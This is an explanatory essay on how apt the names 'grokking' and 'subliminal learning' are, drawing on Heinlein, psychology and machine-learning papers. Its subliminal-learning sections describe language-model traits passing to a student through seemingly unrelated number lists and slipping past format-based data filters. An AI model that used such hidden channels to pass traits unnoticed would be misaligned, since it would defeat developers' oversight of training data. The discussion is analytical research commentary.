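# Grokking and subliminal learning as names borrowed from fiction and psychology

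## The two findings in brief and the terms needed to follow them

In grokking, a neural network soon fits the examples it trains on but scores near chance on unseen examples until much later, when continued training leads it to get nearly all of those right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the effect in *Grokking* and named it with a word from a science-fiction novel. The examples are often sums in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 110 + 5 makes 2 if the count restarts at 113. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 30 percent of all such sums. Accuracy on those sums quickly reached 100 percent, while accuracy on the rest stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the data and then rose to nearly 100 percent.

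Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one language model to another through training data that seem unrelated to the trait. The name comes from psychology. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) restates the design. Researchers give a model the instruction "You love owls," have it continue lists of random-looking numbers, discard every answer that contains anything but numbers, and train a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy never receives the instruction, yet it often comes to name the owl as its favourite animal. In one of Feng and colleagues' more favourable runs, 98 percent of the copy's test answers showed this preference.

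The disagreements over both findings turn largely on details of how researchers train the networks, and those details have a vocabulary of their own.

### How training changes a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as a pair of numbers to add, through layers of simple units to produce an output. Each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. The smallest possible network has a single weight, w, and outputs w times its input. If the correct output for the input 2 is 6, then w should be 3. With w = 1, the network outputs 2, which is off by 4.

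The loss combines such errors into one number that training reduces. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) uses the squared error averaged over all training examples, which is zero only if the network gets every example exactly right. In the one-weight case the loss is 4², or 16. Networks that choose among separate answers, such as language models choosing the next word or word fragment, generally use a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A probability of 10 percent gives a loss of about 2.3, 50 percent gives about 0.7, and 100 percent gives zero.

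A gradient step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient measures how steeply the loss changes with each weight, and a setting called the learning rate scales the step. In the example, the loss is (2w − 6)², its slope at w = 1 is −16, and a learning rate of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.8, to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the loss falls from 16 to 5.76. The next step takes the weight to 2.28. The steps get smaller as the weight approaches 3 because the slope flattens. For the same reason, when a network has almost no training loss left, that loss usually changes the weights very little.

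Some papers count training time in steps and others in epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the number of steps in it depends on the batch size. Nanda and colleagues compute each gradient from the whole training set, so an epoch is a single step. Feng and colleagues use batches of 66 examples, so one pass through 10,000 examples takes about 150 steps.

### Memorizing, generalizing and regularization

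A network can have a low training loss whether or not it has found a rule. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of addition modulo 5, with training examples such as 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table of these three answers and the rule for addition both make no errors on the training examples, but only the rule gives the answer to 2 + 4, which is 1. Ting (2025), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, draws the same contrast using Newton's law of gravity, which predicts where the planets will be without a table of their positions.

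To tell the two apart, researchers hold some examples back. Power and colleagues trained the network on a random fraction of all the equations and kept the rest for checking. Training accuracy is the share of the training examples that the network gets right. Validation accuracy, which many papers call test accuracy, is the share of the held-back examples that it gets right. Addition modulo 5 has 25 ordered pairs, so three training examples leave 22 for validation. A lookup table that guesses at random would get four or five of those right, and the rule would get all 22. "Chance" is the score from guessing, and it drops as the number of possible answers grows. For sums modulo 113, it is under 1 percent.

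A model overfits when it fits its training examples closely but the fit does not carry over to new ones. The usual symptom, according to *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026), is a training loss that keeps falling while the validation loss levels off or climbs. The lookup table is an extreme case. One standard remedy is early stopping, which ends training once validation results stop improving. Early stopping would probably end a grokking run during the long flat stretch, before validation accuracy rises.

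Zhao defines grokking precisely by comparing when training accuracy and validation accuracy first reach a high threshold, such as 99 percent. The grokking delay is the validation time divided by the training time. A network that reaches the threshold at step 1,000 on the training set and at step 100,000 on the validation set has a delay of 100. Zhao warns against using the word for every late improvement in a validation curve. If the two accuracies rise together, however slowly, the run does not count. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) defines the effect in much the same way, as "delayed generalization", a descriptive name that implies nothing about understanding.

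Regularization is any pressure in training towards smaller or simpler changes. The most common form in work on grokking is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step by multiplying it by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and a chosen strength. In the one-weight network, a learning rate of 0.05 and a strength of 1 give a factor of 0.95, so the weight of 1.8 after the first gradient step becomes 1.71. If gradient steps and weight decay keep alternating, the weight settles near 2.65 instead of 3, which makes the network less accurate on its training example.

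In most of their experiments Power and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a strength of 1, which makes the factor 0.999. At that rate, a weight that the loss no longer pushes on would shrink to about 37 percent of its size within 1,000 steps. Power and colleagues also tried a version that pulls the weights back towards their starting values rather than towards zero, and Feng and colleagues use that version when they retrain all the weights of an existing model.

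### Starting points, fine-tuning and distillation

Those starting values, the weights a model has before the training in question begins, are called its initialization. For a new network they are usually random. The initialization can affect the final weights even when training finds a good solution. For example, a network that multiplies its input by the sum of its two weights can again be trained to output 6 for the input 2. Any two weights that add up to 3 give this output. Each gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so a network that starts at (1, 0) ends at (2, 1), and one that starts at (0, 1) ends at (1, 2). The finished networks give the same output for every input, but their weights differ by the same amount as at the start.

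Developers train large language models in stages, and each stage has its own initialization, or starting weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the first stage, pre-training, as weeks or months of exposure to billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on additional data, such as a collection of radiological images, starting from the weights that the earlier training produced.

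Researchers who study subliminal learning use "base model" more loosely, for the pretrained model from which they make both the teacher (the model that produces the training data) and the student (the model they train on that data). In the main number-list experiments by Feng and colleagues, the base model is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

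Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to them. The weights between two layers form a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, and LoRA adds to it the product of two much smaller matrices. At rank 1, these are a single column and a single row. For example, the column (1, 2, 3) and the row (1, 0, 2) produce a matrix with the rows (1, 0, 2), (2, 0, 4) and (3, 0, 6), which are all multiples of the original row. A rank-1 addition to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 2,000 trainable numbers, compared with a million in full fine-tuning. Rank 8 allows a sum of eight such additions. The rank therefore limits how complex the change can be, and a low rank acts as regularization even without weight decay.

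Distillation is training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, usually to pass on ability cheaply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used the written reasoning of its large R1 model to fine-tune smaller ones. In the owl experiment, the teacher has no extra ability to pass on, because teacher and student are the same model apart from the instruction about owls. The researchers choose a kind of output that seems unrelated to owls.

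The measured effect, trait transfer, is how much more often the student shows the trait than a control does. The control may be the model before training, or a student trained on numbers from a teacher that was not given the instruction. If a student names the owl in 60 answers out of 100 and the control does so in 2, the transfer is 58 percentage points. Feng and colleagues ask directly for the favourite animal and also count how often the animal appears in answers to unrelated requests, such as one for a short story. They report the student's rate alongside the model's rate before training, but do not subtract one from the other.

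### Implied claims

An implied claim is something a reader would expect of a thing because of its name, whether or not the people who chose the name assert it. "Shooting star" implies at least two claims, that the object moves fast, which is true, and that it is a star, which is false. The names "grokking" and "subliminal learning" together imply four claims that experiments can provide evidence about.

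- Grokking is sudden. Power and colleagues come close to asserting this one, since they write that validation accuracy sometimes "suddenly begins to increase". The claim might concern only the accuracy curve, or it might concern what happens inside the network, and the two readings need different evidence.
- Grokking is understanding. In ordinary English, to grok something is to understand it thoroughly, and Power and colleagues write of networks "grokking" a pattern. On a modest reading the network only has to have a rule in place of a lookup table. A stronger reading requires something like what a person has who understands addition.
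- In subliminal learning, the data hold a hidden message. On this picture the number lists contain something about owls that a reader with the right key could extract. The subtitle of the 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues encourages it with the phrase "hidden signals in data".
- Subliminal learning acts below some threshold of awareness. Before anyone can test this claim, they have to decide whose awareness it concerns. It could be the student's, or that of a person who inspects the data.

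The four claims can be true or false separately. A jump in accuracy would not establish that a network understands anything, and a network could learn a rule gradually. Likewise, every inspector might miss the influence of data that contain no message. So "grokking" could be right about suddenness and wrong about understanding, or the other way round, and the claims implied by "subliminal" also need to be judged separately.

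## What "grok" and "subliminal" meant before they were borrowed

Both words had a strict sense and a looser one before machine-learning researchers borrowed them. Someone who knows "grok" only as slang for "understand", or "subliminal" only from stories about cinema advertising, will expect different things from the two findings than a science fiction reader or a psychologist would.

### From Mars to the dictionary

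Heinlein (1961) coined "grok" as a Martian word in *Stranger in a Strange Land*, a novel about Valentine Michael Smith, a human raised by Martians who comes to Earth as a young man. The verb literally means "to drink". Water is scarce on Mars, and Martians believe that when someone drinks, the drinker and the water become part of each other. To grok a person or an idea is to merge with it in the same way. The novel defines the verb as to "understand so thoroughly that the observer becomes a part of the observed" (quoted in SF Encyclopedia's *Grok* entry).

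Cusack (2009), in *Science Fiction as Scripture*, explains "grok" as understanding something so totally as to fuse with it. That book is a study of a real church that two American students modelled on the one in the novel. Cowan (2004), in *A Heinlein Concordance*, gives the rough meaning "to be identically equal" and considers "to drink" a literal but misleading translation. Grokking also involves feeling. Dr. Mahmoud, the novel's leading human expert on Martians, explains that you cannot properly hate a thing until you grok it, and that by then you also love it. In this full sense, the name would imply far more about a network that does modular arithmetic than Power and colleagues claim.

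English speakers kept the word but dropped most of its metaphysical meaning. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines it as "to understand intuitively or by empathy". Webster's defined it as "to understand thoroughly because of having empathy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Readers Still Grokking 'Stranger' 30 Years Later*. The word may even have begun to lose its metaphysical meaning within the novel. In the university lecture notes *Robert A. Heinlein*, Delahoyde remarks that the verb appears so often that one begins to suspect it just means "understand", as in "I see".

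Programmers' use of *grok* is probably the most relevant one here, since it already covers machines. The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, gives the word two senses. Applied to people, it connotes "intimate and exhaustive knowledge". Someone who knows the programming language Lisp can write code in it if necessary, while someone who groks Lisp has absorbed its way of thinking and sees programming differently as a result. Applied to programs, it may connote "merely sufficient understanding". The glossary's example is that almost all C compilers now grok a certain data type, which means only that they process it correctly.

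A network that gets every held-back sum right therefore groks addition in the second sense, and we can test this without looking inside the network. It is much harder to tell whether the network also groks addition in something like the first sense. Power and colleagues do not say which sense they had in mind, or whether they were thinking of the novel at all.

### Sudden or slow

Power and colleagues tie the word to accuracy that "suddenly begins to increase", but most of the evidence from the novel suggests that grokking is slow. Delahoyde lists the Martian saying "Waiting is, until fullness", and the Jargon File gives "grok in fullness" as the emphatic form of the verb. A passage in Bookroo's *Stranger in a Strange Land Quotes* says that Martians have no way to express "Haste makes waste" because the idea is too basic to them to need saying. Ross, in *The Intellectual Martian Society of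 "Stranger in a Strange Land"*, describes grokking as "deep, patient contemplation" and notes that the Martians destroyed a neighbouring planet only after millennia of it.

The best evidence that grokking can be sudden is a scene at a zoo. Smith, who has never been able to laugh, stands for a long time in front of a cage of monkeys. A large monkey steals a peanut from a smaller one and beats it, and the smaller one then attacks an even smaller monkey. Smith starts laughing and cannot stop. He has worked out that people laugh because it hurts, and once he recovers, he announces, "I grok people!"

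Smith describes a long build-up to this apparent flash of insight. He says that when he looked at the monkeys, he saw all the cruel and inexplicable things he had seen, heard and read about since he came to live among humans. He had been encountering these things for most of the book. In an early line, also in Delahoyde's notes, he laments that there is "so much to grok, so little to grok from". So grokking in the novel seems to be slow work that can finish abruptly, at least in a human. This is only one scene, though, and Smith is an unusual Martian.

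Programmers distinguish grokking from sudden understanding, for which they have a separate word, "zen". The Jargon File describes zen as similar to grokking but "experienced as a single brief flash". FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, defines zenning something as figuring it out by meditation or in a sudden flash, and grokking it as the "time-extended version". In this vocabulary, the word for a network suddenly learning modular addition would be "zen".

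The older senses of "grok" therefore give little reason to expect a sudden jump. They better fit the long period before it, when a network trains repeatedly on the same examples without improving its validation accuracy. Readers who expect suddenness probably got the idea from the accuracy curves and the wording of the 2022 paper. The history of the word cannot show whether the curves justify that expectation.

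### The limen and how to find it

In psychology, a limen is the sensory threshold above which a person perceives a stimulus, and "subliminal" means below that threshold. Experimenters make an image subliminal by flashing it very briefly, often immediately followed by a second image, called a mask, to interrupt the processing of the first. They make a sound subliminal by playing it too quietly to be perceived or covering it with other sounds.

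It is hard to show that a person did not perceive a stimulus. One method is a forced choice, in which the experimenter flashes a word such as "orange" and makes the participant pick from several words. With four words, guessing gives one right answer in four. The experimenter shortens the flash until participants do no better than that, and this duration is called the objective threshold. Another method is to ask participants how well they think they are doing. The duration at which they believe they are only guessing is the subjective threshold, and it is 30 to 50 milliseconds longer. At durations between the two thresholds, people pick the right word more often than chance while believing that they are guessing.

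Evidence for subliminal influence depends a good deal on which threshold an experimenter uses. In 1984, Cheesman and Merikle found that words flashed at the objective threshold neither helped nor hindered people in recognizing a colour. Longer flashes did have an effect, which grew with duration. Some reports of subliminal influence may therefore come from a lenient definition of "below threshold", under which participants could see a little more than they realized.

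Psychologists can strengthen the case for subliminal perception by comparing a direct measure with an indirect one. For the direct measure, participants report on the stimulus itself, and for the indirect measure, researchers look for its effect on another task. If the indirect measure detects more than the direct one, the stimulus has influenced participants without their being able to identify it. In a standard version, a masked diamond or square appears just before a visible one, and participants say as fast as they can whether the visible shape is a diamond or a square. A matching masked shape speeds up the answer and a conflicting one slows it down. The effect can persist when participants are at chance in identifying the masked shape, and under some conditions it grows as that shape becomes harder to see. These results would be hard to explain if participants were consciously seeing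 the masked shape.

### Vicary's cinema

Most people know the word "subliminal" from a much worse experiment, which the American market researcher James Vicary described at a press conference in September 1957. He said he had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" at 45,699 cinema visitors in Fort Lee, New Jersey, for 1/3,000 of a second at a time. He claimed that popcorn sales had risen 57.5 percent and Coca-Cola sales 18.1 percent. He gave no further details, saying they were part of a confidential patent, and he could not repeat the result when others challenged him to.

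Accounts of what Vicary admitted in 1962 differ. In the milder one, he admitted inflating the results with scientifically unreliable data. In the harsher one, the study was meant to attract customers to a failing business, and he called it "a gimmick" and the amount of data "too small to be meaningful". The manager of the cinema later told the researcher Stuart Rogers that the test had never taken place. The evidence is worthless whichever account is true.

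The story kept circulating after the retraction. In 1974 the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, declared subliminal advertising "contrary to the public interest". People remember the story as one about a short text that somebody slipped into a film and that viewers obeyed without knowing. Readers who think "subliminal learning" in language models involves a hidden message most likely got the idea from this story. In the laboratory sense of the word, a stimulus can be subliminal without carrying a message, as when a masked diamond speeds up a response.

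### What people pick up without noticing

More careful studies of subliminal influence have found real effects, mostly narrow ones. Johan Karremans and colleagues came closest to reproducing the effect Vicary claimed. They gave salty food to half of 105 volunteers to make them thirsty and exposed some to a subliminal message for a brand of iced tea. Among the thirsty volunteers who received the message, 80 percent chose that brand, compared with 20 percent of a control group. The message had no effect on volunteers who were not thirsty. It seems to have influenced how people satisfied a desire they already had, without creating a new one. A meta-analysis of subliminal messaging found no statistically significant effect on consumers' choices between two alternatives, so a single result of this size deserves some caution.

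Learning is a stronger claim than steering because the influence has to last. One experiment used conditioning, in which a person comes to react to a neutral signal because something unpleasant regularly follows it. The experimenters flashed geometric figures too briefly for participants to perceive and gave an electric shock five seconds after each appearance of one particular figure. They then measured changes in the skin's electrical properties before the shock was due. These changes were more frequent than expected after the figure that predicted the shock and less frequent than expected after the others. The participants' bodies had apparently learned to distinguish figures they could not see. This conclusion depends on the figures having been truly invisible, and Cheesman and Merikle's comparison of thresholds is a reason to be careful about assuming that.

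The evidence that hidden audio helps people improve themselves is weaker. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 141 undergraduates with self-concept problems to a form of psychotherapy, subliminal audio, both or a placebo. Therapy improved the students' thinking, self-concept and self-esteem and reduced their anxiety. Subliminal audio had about the same results as the placebo, except that it improved self-concept and reduced irrational thoughts related to self-concept. In another experiment, researchers hid target words in a music track and found no evidence that the words influenced which drink people chose.

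In one run by Feng and colleagues, the owl appeared in 98 percent of a student model's test answers. Judging from this research, a reader would have expected trait transfer in language models to be weak and to depend on an existing leaning, so in this respect the name "subliminal" understates the effect.

### Two ways into machine learning

Power and colleagues put "grokking" in quotation marks when they introduce it, but they never explain the word or mention Heinlein. They also use it in several ways. In the abstract, networks learn by "grokking" a pattern in the data, and the improvement "can happen" well after overfitting, so the delay looks optional. In the list of contributions, the delay is part of the definition. They also describe a learning curve from other researchers' earlier work as "grok-like", although they attribute that curve to difficulty in optimization and not to generalization,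 so the word can only refer to the curve's shape. In a figure caption, they use the verb without an object and write that networks "grok".

Only the abstract, which describes a network grokking a pattern, uses the word in something close to its ordinary meaning. The closest thing to a definition is a remark that the networks in failed runs memorized the training data "without finding any real patterns". On that evidence, the authors probably meant something like the programmers' modest sense, together with a late and abrupt curve. They used the name to label a plot and may not have thought much about it.

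"Subliminal learning" kept more of its old meaning. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) open *Learning Through Noise* by defining the term as learning from stimuli "below the threshold of perception", then call the effect in language models "a similar phenomenon". They cite two psychology papers in *Nature* for the definition, "Perceptual learning without perception" (2001) by Watanabe, Náñez and Sasaki, and "Is subliminal learning really passive?" (2003) by Seitz and Watanabe. Psychologists were using the exact phrase more than twenty years before Cloud and colleagues applied it to language models.

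When Brockers and colleagues define subliminal learning for neural networks, however, they leave out the threshold and require only that the training data be unrelated to the task. In their experiments, a small network learns to recognize handwritten digits, and a student network trains only on the first network's responses to random noise. They count the learning as subliminal if the student then recognizes digits better than chance.

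A psychologist would have to show that the participant could not detect the stimulus and that it had an effect anyway. Brockers and colleagues measure only the effect. Instead of testing for detection, they rely on the data being unrelated to the task. But something unrelated to a task can still be detected, like a loud noise during a spelling test.

The version that *Nature* published in 2026 is titled "Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data", which still mentions hidden signals but no longer includes "subliminal". Cloud and colleagues, or their editors, may also have had doubts about the word.

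### What could be below a model's awareness

Training has no obvious counterpart to the limen. The student processes every number in the lists in full, so none is faint or brief as input, and the loss covers the numbers it is learning to produce. Apart from rounding, gradient steps have no threshold below which an example has no effect, and many tiny changes can add up.

Someone inspecting the data does have something like a threshold, and it depends on how much data they see. Suppose, for illustration, that a teacher with the owl instruction wrote the digit 7 in 11 percent of positions and a control teacher did so in 10 percent. In 100 digits, the expected difference is one 7, while chance typically moves each count by about three. In 10,000 digits, the expected difference is 100, while chance moves each count by only about 30. An inspector who thought to count 7s could therefore easily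 see the difference in a large enough collection of lists, but not in a single list.

So "below awareness" has at least three readings, depending on who fails to notice the influence, and each needs its own test.

On the loosest reading of "subliminal", human readers cannot see the influence in the data. Researchers would test this with a forced choice, much as in the laboratory, by showing people lists from the owl teacher and from a control teacher and checking whether they can sort them better than chance. If they cannot, the lists are inconspicuous. But in the psychological experiments, the same person misses the stimulus and responds to it, which makes the results surprising. Here, a person cannot see in a list of numbers what a network can learn from it, which is not very surprising by itself.

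Another reading is that "subliminal" data gets past a filter, a program that removes suspicious examples before training. Brockers and colleagues describe the 2025 result this way, as transfer that survived the removal of every explicit reference to the teacher's preference. A developer who wants to keep an unwanted trait out of a model would probably care most about this reading. Whether data is subliminal in this sense depends on the filter. The numbers-only rule in the owl experiment checks the format, so it would miss the surplus of 7s, but a filter that counted digits would catch it.

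The remaining reading is that the student cannot report the influence. It is the only one of the three that makes the learner the unaware party, as psychologists do. The student in the owl experiment readily reports the trait itself, but it might be unable to report where the preference came from, much as a thirsty volunteer knows which iced tea he picked but not why.

The psychologists' comparison of direct and indirect measures could be adapted to test whether a student model is influenced subliminally in their sense. Trait transfer is the indirect measure. For the direct measure, researchers could show the student number lists and ask which animal the teacher had been told to love. A student that answers "owl" to nearly everything would also answer "owl" here, so researchers would need to use equal numbers of lists from teachers with four different animals. A student that always said "owl"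 would then score 25 percent, which is chance. If a student showed strong trait transfer but still scored at chance, psychologists could recognize the influence as subliminal, and researchers would not have to decide whether the model is conscious.

Even this test works only for models that can answer questions. The digit-recognizing networks of Brockers and colleagues cannot report anything, so the lack of a report is no evidence that they were unaware of the influence. Calling learning in such a network subliminal can only mean that the training data look irrelevant to an outside observer.

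## Whether grokking is sudden

The first figure in the paper by Power and colleagues plots a single training run on division modulo 97, which they present as a dramatic example of grokking. The climb in validation accuracy took up most of the run's training steps, although in the plot accuracy appears to stay flat for a long stretch and then shoot up.

### Division modulo 97

Dividing x by y modulo 97 means finding the number c, from 0 to 96, for which c times y leaves a remainder of x when divided by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 times 2 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. There are 97 choices for x and 96 for y, because y can't be zero, which makes 9,312 equations. Power and colleagues trained a network on a random half of them and kept the rest for validation. Random guessing would get about 1 percent right.

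The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but a tiny one with two layers and about 400,000 weights. It received each number as a separate abstract symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 49 comes after 48. Power and colleagues compare the task, filling in the blanks in a large table, to solving a Sudoku.

Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy improved very little until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. At the paper's usual batch size of 512 examples, the model took about 110 passes through the training set to fit it and about 110,000 to generalize. The validation loss got worse from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell again.

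Power and colleagues write that validation accuracy began to rise after 1,000 times as many steps as the network needed to fit the training data. By their own step counts, the rise began after a little over 100 times as many steps, and 1,000 fits the end of the rise better. To emphasize how late generalization can begin, they gave this run ten times their usual number of steps and left out weight decay.

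### Smaller training sets and failed runs

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues measured this on a different task, combining two rearrangements of five objects into one. When they trained on 25 to 30 percent of the equations, each percentage point removed raised the median time to 99 percent validation accuracy by 40 to 50 percent. Over five points, that compounds to a five- to eightfold increase. The time to fit the training set hardly changed and stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy tended to rise together, so there was little grokking.

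Nanda and colleagues found similar limits for addition modulo 113. Their networks grokked when they trained on 30 to 50 percent of the sums. With 60 percent or more they generalized at once, and with 10 or 20 percent they did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. So the dramatic curves come from a fairly narrow band of training-set sizes. (Why the delay has the length it has is a question for a later section.)

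Networks never generalized on some operations. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, validation accuracy did not rise substantially even when Power and colleagues trained on 95 percent of the equations. The rule's irregularity alone does not explain the difficulty, since networks did learn an operation that divides x by y if y is odd and subtracts y from x if y is even.

"Never" here means within 100,000 steps, the usual budget, and the division run had barely begun to improve by then. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with longer training, though the comparison is imperfect because most of the other runs had weight decay. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) recommends treating such a run the way medical statisticians treat a patient who is still alive when a study ends. The event had not happened by the last observation, and nobody knows whether it would have happened later.

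### How the axis makes a jump

The graph of the division run has a logarithmic step axis, so every tenfold increase takes up the same width. If the axis runs from 1 to 1,000,000, the wait from step 1,000 to step 100,000 fills a third of it, and the climb from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 fills a sixth. But the wait lasted 99,000 steps, and the climb lasted up to 900,000. On a linear axis, the curve would be flat for about a tenth of the width and climb over the rest. The real climb could be shorter, because accuracy may have stayed low for part of that interval, but it would have to fit into about a ninth of the interval to be as short as the wait.

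A logarithmic axis lets readers see the network fit its training data. On a linear axis, the first 1,000 steps, when this happens, would fill only a thousandth of the width. But a logarithmic axis also makes slow changes late in training look fast. A rise from step 100,000 to step 200,000 looks exactly as steep as the same rise from step 1,000 to step 2,000, although it takes 100 times as long.

*Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (Miller, Gleeson and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by fitting the same S-shaped curve to training and validation accuracy and comparing the steepest slopes. It varies the delay in two simple settings, a linear model that learns to copy another and a small network that learns whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, with irrelevant bits added to lengthen the delay. In both settings, longer delays relative to training time went with gentler rises, which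 doesn't fit the popular picture of a very long wait followed by a very sharp jump.

A single curve is also weak evidence because small changes in setup can alter a run's outcome. Ootani reports that for 16 to 19 percent of random starting points, whether a tiny network grokked depended on the floating-point environment, which affects how a computer rounds numbers. The overall share of runs that grokked did not change significantly. Small validation sets can also mislead. In one of Ootani's experiments, four runs appeared to exceed the theoretical maximum accuracy when judged by the best of about 150 checks on 30 examples, but none exceeded it on final accuracy.

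### Why accuracy can jump when nothing else does

A network gets an example right when it gives the correct answer the highest probability, even by a small margin. Zhao imagines a network in which the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every validation example while one wrong answer stays slightly ahead. Accuracy stays at zero, but the loss, which depends on the probability of the correct answer, falls from 4.6 to 0.8.

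This explains why one example flips abruptly from wrong to right, but not why thousands flip at about the same time. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose internal structure for a task grows smoothly, and points out that accuracy rises sharply if many examples flip at similar strengths of that structure. Suppose the strength grows steadily from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps. If every example flips somewhere between 0.50 and 0.55, accuracy goes from 0 to 100 percent in 500 steps. If the flips are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the same rise takes 8,000 steps.

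Thresholds cannot be the whole explanation. The validation loss has no threshold, so in Zhao's example it would improve long before accuracy did. But in the division run it got worse during the wait, and in Nanda and colleagues' runs it stayed high until about when accuracy rose, then dropped. If a network was making progress in that time, something must have kept that progress from improving its answers to unseen examples. Finding out requires looking at how the network computes those answers.

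### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 and found its circuit, the part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. The circuit turns addition into rotation.

1. The network places a and b on a circle. It represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p, and b in the same way. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle.
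2. It adds the two angles. If A and B are the angles for a and b, then cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The middle of the network computes these products and sums.
3. It compares the result with each possible answer c. The score for c is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which has its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It does all this for a few frequencies at once and adds up the scores. The answer with the highest total wins.

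Adding p to a number adds k full turns to its angle, which returns it to the same point on the circle, so the circuit needs no separate step for the wrap-around.

If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9, which is 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The answer 2 therefore scores cos(0) = 1, while 1 and 3, each a seventh of a turn away, score 0.62. The table gives the scores for this sum at all three distinct frequencies.

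| Possible answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the correct answer leads by only 0.38. With all three, it leads by 3.5, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another. Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is larger. Modulo 113, the nearest wrong answers at frequency 1 score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer.

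The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both, but frequency 52 lowers its total with a score of −0.65.

The evidence that the network works this way is strong. A sum of five cosine waves accounts for 95 percent of the variation in its scores, and 433 of the 512 units in its middle layer respond mostly to a single frequency. The best evidence is that the loss rose significantly when Nanda and colleagues deleted any of the five key frequencies from the output, but fell by 70 percent when they deleted everything else, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each.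 The next section discusses the separate question of whether having such a circuit amounts to understanding addition.

### Watching the circuit grow

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished circuit, they could look for traces of it in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change before the network's visible performance does.

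Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output is reduced to a constant and the waves at the key frequencies. It is low if the circuit would get the sums right on its own. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training sums alone when only the key frequencies are deleted. A network that has just memorized those sums hardly relies on the key frequencies, so its excluded loss is low. The loss rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit even for sums it had already memorized.

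In the main run, these measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Validation loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The middle phase covers nearly all of the plateau, the long flat stretch in validation accuracy. The network gets every training sum right throughout this phase, but it shifts from relying on memorized answers to relying mostly on the circuit. Validation accuracy jumps only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution.

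This also explains why the validation loss showed no progress. On a sum the network has never seen, the memorizing part can't supply the correct answer, but it still changes the scores. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 2 points and the memorizing part shifts each score up or down by about 5. The network will usually be wrong, although the circuit alone would be right. The network gets the sum right once the circuit has grown strong enough or the interference has shrunk enough. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that, during training, a network restricted to the key frequencies got more unseen sums right than the full network did.

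The same phases appeared in the other four networks. All five had memorized the training sums by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each. A run without weight decay did not grok, and its excluded loss did not rise. Long training is therefore not enough on its own to make excluded loss rise.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, notes that researchers typically derive measures like these from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues needed the final network to know which five frequencies to look for. They also computed the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and took the highest, which does not require that knowledge, and got broadly similar curves. Relying on hindsight is not much of a problem for a claim about what had already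 happened by epoch 5,000, but it is a problem for prediction, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance when the jump will come.

### Features that are ready before the answers

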